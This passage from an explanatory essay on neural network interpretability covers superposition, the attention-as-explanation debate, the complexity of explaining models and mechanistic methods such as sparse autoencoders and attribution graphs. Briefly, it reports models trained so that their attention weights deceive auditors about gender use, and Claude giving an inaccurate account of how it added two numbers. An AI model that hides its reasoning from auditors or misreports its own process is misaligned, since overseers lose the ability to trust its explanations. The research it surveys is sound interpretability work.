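Both accounts predict that the exponent depends on the data, while strong superposition predicts that it mostly doesn't. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. Liu and Gore cite a calculation from the statistics of language that predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of training data. This fits early training, but later the exponent is closer to one third. They suggest that different explanations may hold at different stages. Superposition also isn't the only possible explanation for an exponent near 1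 for width. Liu and colleagues mention an older model in which the loss falls as 1/*m* because many parts of a network do the same noisy task and their errors average out, although they think this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

Superposition may also affect how quickly a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to imitate a fixed table of weights. Without superposition, the networks learned common features first and rare ones much later, at a speed that depended on the data. In one case, the loss fell as about 1/*t*^0.09, where *t* is training time. When they forced the features to share dimensions, the networks learned them in parallel, and in the middle of training the loss fell as roughly 1/*t* whatever the data. However, they used random directions that the networks couldn't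 adjust, and the result doesn't match the exponent of one third that Liu and Gore report for language models. Liu and Gore explain that exponent by the softmax function, without superposition.

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore worked on all four studies cited here that connect superposition to power laws, so this evidence comes largely from one group.

### Do performance and opacity share a cause?

In the toy model, there is a strong case that the lower loss and the difficulty of reading the network have the same cause. Letting features share dimensions lowered the loss, but it also means that not every feature can have its own neuron. Forcing each neuron to have one meaning would require the network to drop most of its features or become much wider.

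The shared cause is feature packing, though, not widening. If the number of features stays the same, widening a network reduces their overlap, which should make them easier to separate. Larger language models may be harder to read because they represent more features, but the toy model can't show this, since its features are fixed in advance.

For language models, Liu and colleagues measured overlap only in the output layer, a gap in the argument that Shi and colleagues point out. Overlap also causes the least trouble there for someone trying to interpret the model, because every row in the layer's table belongs to a known token. Features in the middle layers have no such labels, so researchers have to estimate their directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders, and overlap makes this harder.

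Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small transformers in 152 combinations of depth and width. They scored each model on a measure that combines how strongly changes to the input affected the output with how much the effects of different changes overlapped. Among models of the same size with 10 million to 50 million weights, those with lower scores nearly always had lower loss (the correlations were at least 0.95). Among models with 1 million or 1.6 million weights, the correlation was slightly negative. The measure doesn't separate strength from overlap or count features, so the results support a link between loss and interference but don't show that superposition causes it.

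The 1/*m* rule also depends on how often each feature occurs, as Shi and colleagues stress. Anyone can count tokens, but nobody has a complete list of the features in the middle layers, let alone their frequencies. If a few of those features are far more common than the rest, the toy model predicts a different exponent.

The toy model also only stores features and returns them, while a transformer has to compute new ones. To close a Python string, for example, it might combine "a string is open" and "it opened with a double mark" into a new feature that is active only when both are. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit showed in 2024 that computing features can require a much wider network than storing them. If only a few features are active at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But if a network with a fixed number of layers must be able to compute any chosen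 list of such combinations, the maximum length of the list grows a little more slowly than the square of the width, because the weights have to specify which features to combine and a layer of width *m* has only about *m*² weights. Doubling the width could therefore square the number of features that a layer can store, but it would not quite quadruple the number of combinations that the network can compute.

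Small experiments show that networks don't always learn to share neurons for computation. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that began in 2025, when Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a simple function to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to unintended mixing of features in the setup, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. In a corrected version, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features.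 Neither experiment used cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained on.

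## Why is a network hard to read when every weight is visible?

Superposition is one of several reasons people can't understand a transformer by reading its weights. Some of the others would remain even if every feature had its own neuron.

### Numbers without names

The most obvious reason is size. At 5,000 to a page, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would fill 35 million pages. A national telephone directory is long too, but anyone can use it because each entry means something by itself. A weight of 0.037 means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on the activation it multiplies and on all the other weights that feed the same neuron.

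People who write rules also use words that their readers know, whereas gradient descent only reduces the loss. Sometimes the result matches a human concept anyway. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers who inspected neurons in recurrent networks around 2015 found some that tracked quotation marks and brackets. In other cases the method is one that nobody expected. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. When Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network in 2023, they found that it converted the numbers into waves and combined them with trigonometric formulas such as

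cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Somebody who searched the weights for a subtraction step would not have found one.

### Many heads, one task

A network can also spread a simple task over many parts, none of which does the whole task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A rule-based system would need only one rule: IF one of two names has appeared twice THEN the other name comes next. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in several layers that contribute to the answer. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, some steer later heads away from it, and some copy the remaining name.

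They then disabled the heads that normally copy the name. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little began copying the name instead. Thomas McGrath and colleagues saw similar compensation in 2023 when they removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion weights.

Redundancy can mislead a researcher who tests one part at a time. Suppose two heads each supply one unit of evidence for an answer, and a later layer caps the total at one. Removing either head leaves the total at one, so neither seems to matter, but if both are removed, the model no longer gives the answer. To rule out such cases in GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to test 10,296 pairs of heads, and then 487,344 groups of three. A rule base can also contain redundant rules with the same conclusion, but anyone can find them by searching for that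 conclusion.

The same part may also do different jobs for different inputs. In 2023, Rhys Gould and colleagues described an attention head that mainly maps an item in a series to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday, but also helps to complete acronyms. A label based only on days and numbers would be wrong for other texts. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't naturally divide into the neurons, heads and layers that engineers build it from.

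### Can attention weights serve as reasons?

Attention weights add up to 1 and belong to particular words, so a program can shade the words with the largest weights and present them as the reasons for a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this is justified. Its main models used recurrent networks, not transformers. In each, the network read the text in both directions, and then a single attention layer averaged the hidden states and passed the result to a classifier.

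In one example, a model correctly judged a film review to be negative, with most of the attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, especially "was", and kept the rest of the model fixed. The prediction barely changed. High attention on a word therefore doesn't show that the model based its prediction on that word.

They ran two versions of this experiment on many texts. In one, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the typical change in the prediction, which for the film review was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, they searched for *adversarial* weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were almost as different as the measure allowed. The main exception was a test on hospital records,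 where shifting the attention weights did change the prediction for patients the model classed as diabetic. In these records, a few words are nearly enough to tell whether a patient has diabetes.

Jain and Wallace also compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings, one by how sensitive the prediction was to each word and one by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement between attention and sensitivity was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In simpler models without the recurrent network, it was at least 0.65 on all the classification tasks. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, because it mixes information between words before the model applies attention. The vector at "was", for example,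 may already contain information about "waste".

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the adversarial experiment was too easy. An attention layer computes a weighted average, and many sets of weights can give the same average. If three words supply evidence of 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the second gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The average film review had 179 tokens, and the classifier needed only a single number. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

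Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they gave every word the same weight, the score for classifying news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could hardly explain success on that task. They also retrained the original model from eight different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot even between these ordinary models, which made the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there less surprising.

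They then trained a complete adversarial model to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than choosing weights for one text at a time, but on all four remaining datasets they found adversarial models that classified about as well as the original. Their attention differed from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69.

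Finally, they tested whether attention weights contain useful information about words. They gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbors. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
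| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model most, except on anemia, where the adversarial weights helped just as much. So ordinary training seems to produce attention weights that identify informative words. However, a word can be informative for the task in general without being the reason for a particular prediction, and this test doesn't distinguish the two.

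The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison of rankings convincing and confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with very different attention weights. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that a model might rarely produce their substitute weights. They differed mainly over what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted it to identify the words responsible for the output, so they counted it as a failure when attention to quite different words could produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw attention as one explanation among possibly several, and thought its adequacy depends on whether the user needs a faithful explanation or only a plausible one.

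### What later work settled

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models whose real attention weights could deceive an auditor. This weakened one possible reply to Jain and Wallace, that nobody would meet an adversarial model in practice. Some of the models used gendered words to guess people's occupations but gave those words very little attention. In an experiment, these weights convinced human reviewers that the predictions didn't depend on gender.

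How easily adversarial training can produce different attention weights depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Transformers add complications that the original dispute did not cover. A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight has little effect if the vector is small. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that heads in BERT, a transformer from Google, often gave large weights to punctuation and separator marks, but the vectors there were so small that they contributed little. Attention layers also mix information between positions, as Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks did. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so it produces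 9,216 sets of attention weights for every text.

The evidence is now strong enough to reject attention weights alone as faithful explanations. Researchers can still use them to guess where a head gets its information, then test that guess by changing the head's input or output.

### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Rules may only seem easier to explain because most examples contain so few of them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) avoids relying on human judgment by comparing how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about different models' decisions. It covers three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A *free binary decision diagram* is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and it never repeats a question along a path. A *perceptron* adds up weighted inputs and compares the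 total with a threshold. A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary network with hidden layers.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer inputs guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
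| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

As before, P means polynomial time. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Most experts think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. #P is a class of counting problems, the hardest of which are probably harder than all of these.

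The first question is easy for a perceptron. Suppose a welfare office gives a heating grant when this score is zero or more:

4 × pensioner + 3 × lives alone + 2 × disability − 3 × savings − 2

Ana is a pensioner and lives alone, with no disability and no savings, so her score is 5. If she were not a pensioner, the score would fall by 4. Living with somebody or having savings would each lower it by 3, and having a disability would raise it. The largest reduction leaves her with 1, which still qualifies for the grant. Adding either of the other reductions brings her to −2, so she would lose the grant after a minimum of two changes. With a thousand inputs, a program could still find the minimum by sorting the reductions and subtracting the largest ones first.

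This method can fail once there is a hidden layer. Suppose the office instead gives the grant to pensioners who live alone and to disabled people with low incomes. Two neurons are enough:

*h*₁ = max(0, pensioner + lives alone − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, disability + low income − 1)

The office gives the grant if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at least 1. Ben meets all four conditions, so both neurons output 1. He loses the grant only if both neurons turn off, which requires changing at least one of the two facts that feed each neuron. With many such neurons whose pairs of facts overlap, finding the fewest changes means finding the smallest set of facts that includes at least one from every pair. This is *vertex cover*, an NP-complete problem that Barceló and colleagues used to prove their result for multilayer networks.

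Under standard assumptions, all four questions are easier to answer for decision diagrams than for multilayer networks, and the first three are also easier for perceptrons than for multilayer networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same order for explanations of the form "you would have been refused even if your income had been lower". Whether decision diagrams or perceptrons are easier depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a further assumption and with limits on the size of the weights, deeper networks can be harder to explain, for example with 36 layers compared with 6. They warn that all these results concern the worst case and that their notion of interpretability is not the definitive one.

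### Are rules any easier?

Barceló and colleagues did not include a list of rules in their study. This matters because each neuron in the grant network could be written as a rule, such as "IF the person is a pensioner AND lives alone THEN give the grant". Finding the fewest changes that would make Ben lose the grant is then the same problem as before, and it is just as hard when there are many overlapping rules. The difficulty comes from how the conditions interact, whether they are written as rules or weights.

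In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) studied lists of rules in which the first matching rule decides the case. They looked for a set of facts that guarantees the decision and contains nothing unnecessary. A program can always find such a set quickly for a decision tree, but they proved that no method is always fast for a list of rules unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt.

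The rule that fires may be a poor guide to such a set. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva wrote the same logical pattern as the grant policy in the form of a list of eight rules. For a disabled pensioner with a low income who doesn't live alone, the rule that fires tests all four facts, although the disability and the low income are enough. A trace can also leave out a sufficient reason. Based on another of their examples, an office might use this list:

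1. IF the applicant has savings AND owns a home THEN refuse.
2. ELSE IF the applicant has no other grant THEN approve.
3. ELSE refuse.

An applicant with savings, a home and another grant is refused under the first rule. The trace shows the savings and the home, so the applicant might sell the home and apply again. But the other grant is enough by itself for a refusal. The trace accurately records what the program did, but it doesn't show what would have to change for the application to succeed.

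These problems can still be manageable in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a program to learn 360 rule lists from data, each with 6 to 2,055 rules. They then used a logic solver on an ordinary laptop to find every minimal explanation for every case in the data, which took at most half an hour per list.

An explanation that guarantees a decision can be very long, so researchers also look for sets of facts that make the decision probable. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding a minimal set of this kind for a single decision is NP-hard even for a decision tree. One reason is that adding a true fact can lower the probability. Suppose the disabled pensioner's four facts are each equally likely to be true or false for people in general. If we know only about the disability, the probability of a grant is 62.5%. If we also learn that the person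 doesn't live alone, it falls to 50%. A program that adds or removes one fact at a time can therefore miss the right set.

Averaged over all cases, knowing more of a model's inputs never makes its decisions harder to predict. Bassan and colleagues used this to prove that a program can quickly find a minimal set of inputs that usually determines a model's decisions across a fixed dataset, even if the model is a neural network. Such a set describes the model's general behavior but doesn't explain why a particular person was refused.

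### Questions about every possible text

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the broader question of whether any input makes a given transformer answer yes. For the idealized transformers that theorists often study, this question is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every such transformer. It becomes decidable in some versions with numbers of fixed width, as in real computers, but answering it can still take exponential time or more.

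*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that this question is EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers, as is checking whether two of them always agree. In the worst case, the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Unlike the results for multilayer networks, this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. The paper also shows that every such transformer has an equivalent formula in linear temporal logic, which describes patterns by their order, such as "a quotation mark has opened and no matching one has followed". The formula may have to be exponentially larger than the transformer, which can make it far too long to read.

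Neither result shows a difference in principle between transformers and rule-based systems. An unrestricted rule language can express any program, so some questions about how its programs behave across all possible inputs are also undecidable. The results also have little bearing on how hard it is to explain one answer to one short text.

### Running the models by hand

Lipton's strictest test, whether a person can work through the whole calculation by hand, doesn't always favor rules over networks. A clerk with ten welfare rules can finish a case in a few minutes. With 10,000 rules, checking each one for five seconds takes about 14 hours, and the clerk may have to go through them again after each new conclusion. Ten rounds would take more than three working weeks, although a good index would let the clerk skip most of the rules. The two-neuron grant network takes less than a minute, and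 a network with 100 weights would take about 17 minutes at ten seconds per multiplication.

A small network is therefore easier to run by hand than a large rule base, as Lipton argued. But the clerk may learn only the answer from running it. If nobody had explained the two neurons in the grant network, the clerk could still work out the policy by trying all 16 combinations of the four facts. With 40 facts, there would be more than a trillion combinations, too many to try by hand.

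The neurons in the grant network are easy to understand because a person chose their weights to express two rules. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can quickly turn any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a network of such neurons. People could translate a large set of logical rules this way and label every neuron with the condition it tests, without losing any meaning. A network can therefore be made of numbers and still be readable. Trained networks are hard to read because gradient descent produces weights without labels, and because superposition, redundancy and changing roles may leave no simple label to add afterwards.

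The size of a network and the interaction between its parts distinguish it from a rule-based system only in degree. XCON's thousands of rules were hard to maintain for both reasons, while a small network may have few parts and little interaction between them. A hand-written rule differs in kind from a weight because it has named parts and a stated meaning. A doctor can object to the age limit in MYCIN's tetracycline rule without reading the rest of the program, but cannot object to a weight of 0.037 in the same way.

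A rule's wording gives readers a claim to check against the program's behavior, whereas researchers studying a trained network have to come up with the claim themselves before they can test it. Even so, rule 5,000 in an ordered list takes effect only if none of the 4,999 rules before it applies, so its wording doesn't fully determine when it matters. A rule's author may also have used a term loosely, as MYCIN's developers did with "significance".

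## Can researchers recover readable algorithms from a trained transformer?

Researchers have worked out complete algorithms for a few small networks that do a single task. In large language models, they have found only pieces of algorithms, usually for one prompt at a time. This work, called *mechanistic interpretability*, resembles reconstructing a program's source code from its machine instructions, except that a trained network never had source code.

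### Propose, intervene, check

A researcher first proposes how specific parts of the network perform a task. For the Python task, the proposal might be that one attention head finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The researcher then changes that head and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

A common way to test such a proposal is *activation patching*, which Tan and colleagues used to find the heads that look up facts. Here, the researcher would replace the head's output for a double-quoted string with its output for the single-quoted version. If the proposal is right, the model should now close the string with a single mark. If it still predicts a double mark, the head doesn't choose the closing mark, or doesn't choose it alone.

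The intervention is necessary because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Researchers often train a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations, to detect a property such as whether a string is open. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but later layers may not use it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports only claims near the bottom. The claim that a feature explains the network's computation is near the top and requires an intervention and a measurement of what changes.

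### Induction heads

One early success concerned repeated text. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found pairs of attention heads in small transformers that approximate this rule:

IF the current token is A AND an earlier A was followed by B THEN predict B.

Suppose a text mentions "Ana Petrov" and later "Ana" again. In an early layer, an attention head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "Petrov" records that "Ana" came before. In a later layer, a second head's query at the repeated "Ana" matches keys with that record, so the head attends mostly to "Petrov" and raises its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues called this second head an *induction head*. The mechanism doesn't depend on particular words, so it also works on random sequences of tokens.

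A one-layer transformer can't do this in the same way, because its key at "Petrov" contains no information about the preceding token. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tested this explanation by changing the design so that each key could include that information, and one-layer models then gained the ability. They also found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. In small models without feed-forward layers, disabling the heads removed most of this improvement. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

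The rule is only an approximation. Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, such as a word and its translation.

### Modular addition

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed in 2023, which added numbers as if on a clock, had 113 hours on its clock and one transformer layer. They described its algorithm in three steps:

1. The network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, with the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The constant *w* sets how far the point turns for each hour.
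2. It multiplies and combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* to get cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees. For 8 + 7, a cosine wave that turns 30 degrees per hour gives the correct answer, 3, a score of cos 360° = 1, but it gives 2 and 4 a score of 0.87, so the margin is small. A second wave that turns 150 degrees per hour also gives 1 for the answer 3, but −0.87 for 2 and 4. Adding the two waves gives a total of 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbors. The next-highest total is 1, for the answers 1 and 5.

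The trained network used five of 56 possible waves. It failed when Nanda and colleagues removed these five from its output scores, but did slightly better than before when they removed everything else. The algorithm also helped explain why the network suddenly began to solve new examples long after it had memorized its training examples. Measurements showed that the wave mechanism had grown gradually before this improvement.

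This is about as complete as an explanation of a trained network gets, but the task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could test all of them. The explanation may not apply to other networks that do the same task, because Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed later in 2023 that modest changes to the network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm.

### Sparse autoencoders

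In a language model, superposition makes neurons poor units for this kind of analysis. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find the directions of features. It converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *z* that is nearly all zeros, then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

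Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one candidate feature, and each entry of *z* is how active that feature is. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss for one activation vector as

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first part penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, and the constant *λ* sets the size of that penalty. For example, three features in a plane might have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The vector (−1, 1.73) is twice the second direction. It is also the sum of the first direction, the third direction and three times the second. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the first has a penalty of 2*λ* and the second a penalty of 5*λ*, so training favors the one with a single active feature.

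The output is a short list of unnamed active features for each token. To label a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was activated by mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and by photographs of it. When the researchers raised that feature's activation, the model repeatedly mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

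The reconstruction loses information, though. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations in the same year. With the reconstructed activations in place of the originals, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth as much computation.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for mapping these connections. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers with sparse features. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer transformer, the replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original in half of the cases they tested, which excluded tokens that the original predicted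 wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error back as a correction that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The input to each feature is then the sum of every earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Each contribution becomes an arrow in an *attribution graph*. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important features, typically nine out of ten. The rest still account for about 80% of the behavior, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. Researchers then group related features by hand.

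An attribution graph resembles MYCIN's history tree, since both record the steps behind one answer. But the tree contains the rules that MYCIN ran, while the graph describes a replacement for the model and uses labels that researchers inferred from examples. Researchers therefore have to test the graph on the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so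 the two-step path was only part of the mechanism.

The method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In one of the French examples, a crucial interaction between "opposite" and "large" works by changing the attention weights, so it doesn't appear in the graph. Some of the tests are also weaker than they seem, because the intervention itself guarantees that certain features will respond as the graph predicts, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's final output.

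### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the model adding 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path works with approximate sizes, where features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another works with the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. Together, the paths lead to 95. People learn a different method at school, in which they add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

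The last-digit path is easy to write as a rule:

IF one number ends in 6 AND the other ends in 9 THEN the sum ends in 5.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the approximate path hardly changed and the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are good evidence for separate paths, but describing the model this way doesn't capture its arithmetic exactly.

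The last-digit feature is also active in texts that don't look like addition problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A person writing an addition rule would probably not have thought of this use.

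They then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1, although the graph for its answer contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives a rough estimate that attribution graphs provided the researchers with satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. MYCIN, in contrast, could print a trace for every consultation.

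### Words the model doesn't write

In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It shows which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to write, either now or later in the text. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the model's final vectors, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table *J* for the layer. The lens multiplies an activation vector *h* by *J*, then applies the model's usual output step to get a score for every token:

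lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*Jh*))

Here *W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's own output table, and norm rescales the vector. Unlike a transcoder, the lens needs no separate training.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

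These directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but they have a large effect on its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues estimated each unstated concept's direction by another method and split it into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part was only about 10–15% of the whole, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they kept the readable part from changing in response.

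Many computations don't use these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they had it continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width with no character count appearing in the lens.

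The lens also shows only single-token concepts, and it lists them without showing how they relate to one another. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It recovers part of what a rule-based system would keep in its working memory, but not the rules. The "workspace" in the title refers to a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but the experiments on reasoning don't depend on the comparison.

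### When a simple probe works better

If sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, those features should be useful for practical tasks. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared an ordinary linear probe on a model's activations with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new kinds. Training the autoencoder on more suitable conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant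 information. After these results, the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

The test favored the probe in one respect. A probe needs labeled examples, so it can only detect a property that somebody has already thought of, while an autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar argument for attribution graphs, since they expect finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it.

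### Unstable features

The features may not be the model's natural units. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and no size is clearly correct. David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, called *absorption*, in 2024. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" represented that information instead. The penalty on activity encourages absorption because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. A researcher who relied on the label "starts with S" would be wrong about "short" and would have no warning of the exception.

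The features an autoencoder finds also change between training runs. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random starting weights. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3, only about 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. The others may still correspond to real patterns in the text, but they can't all belong to a single correct list.

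### Nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders can recover known features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

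This test was difficult because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.45, almost half the strength of a real signal. The best design still found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so recovery was possible in principle, at least in that case. Another design found three out of 3,200 but still reproduced about 67% of the variation. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

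Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check there. They trained autoencoders in which every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a similarity of at least 0.8. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions, these restricted versions should have done much worse. They did not:

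| Test | Ordinary training | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
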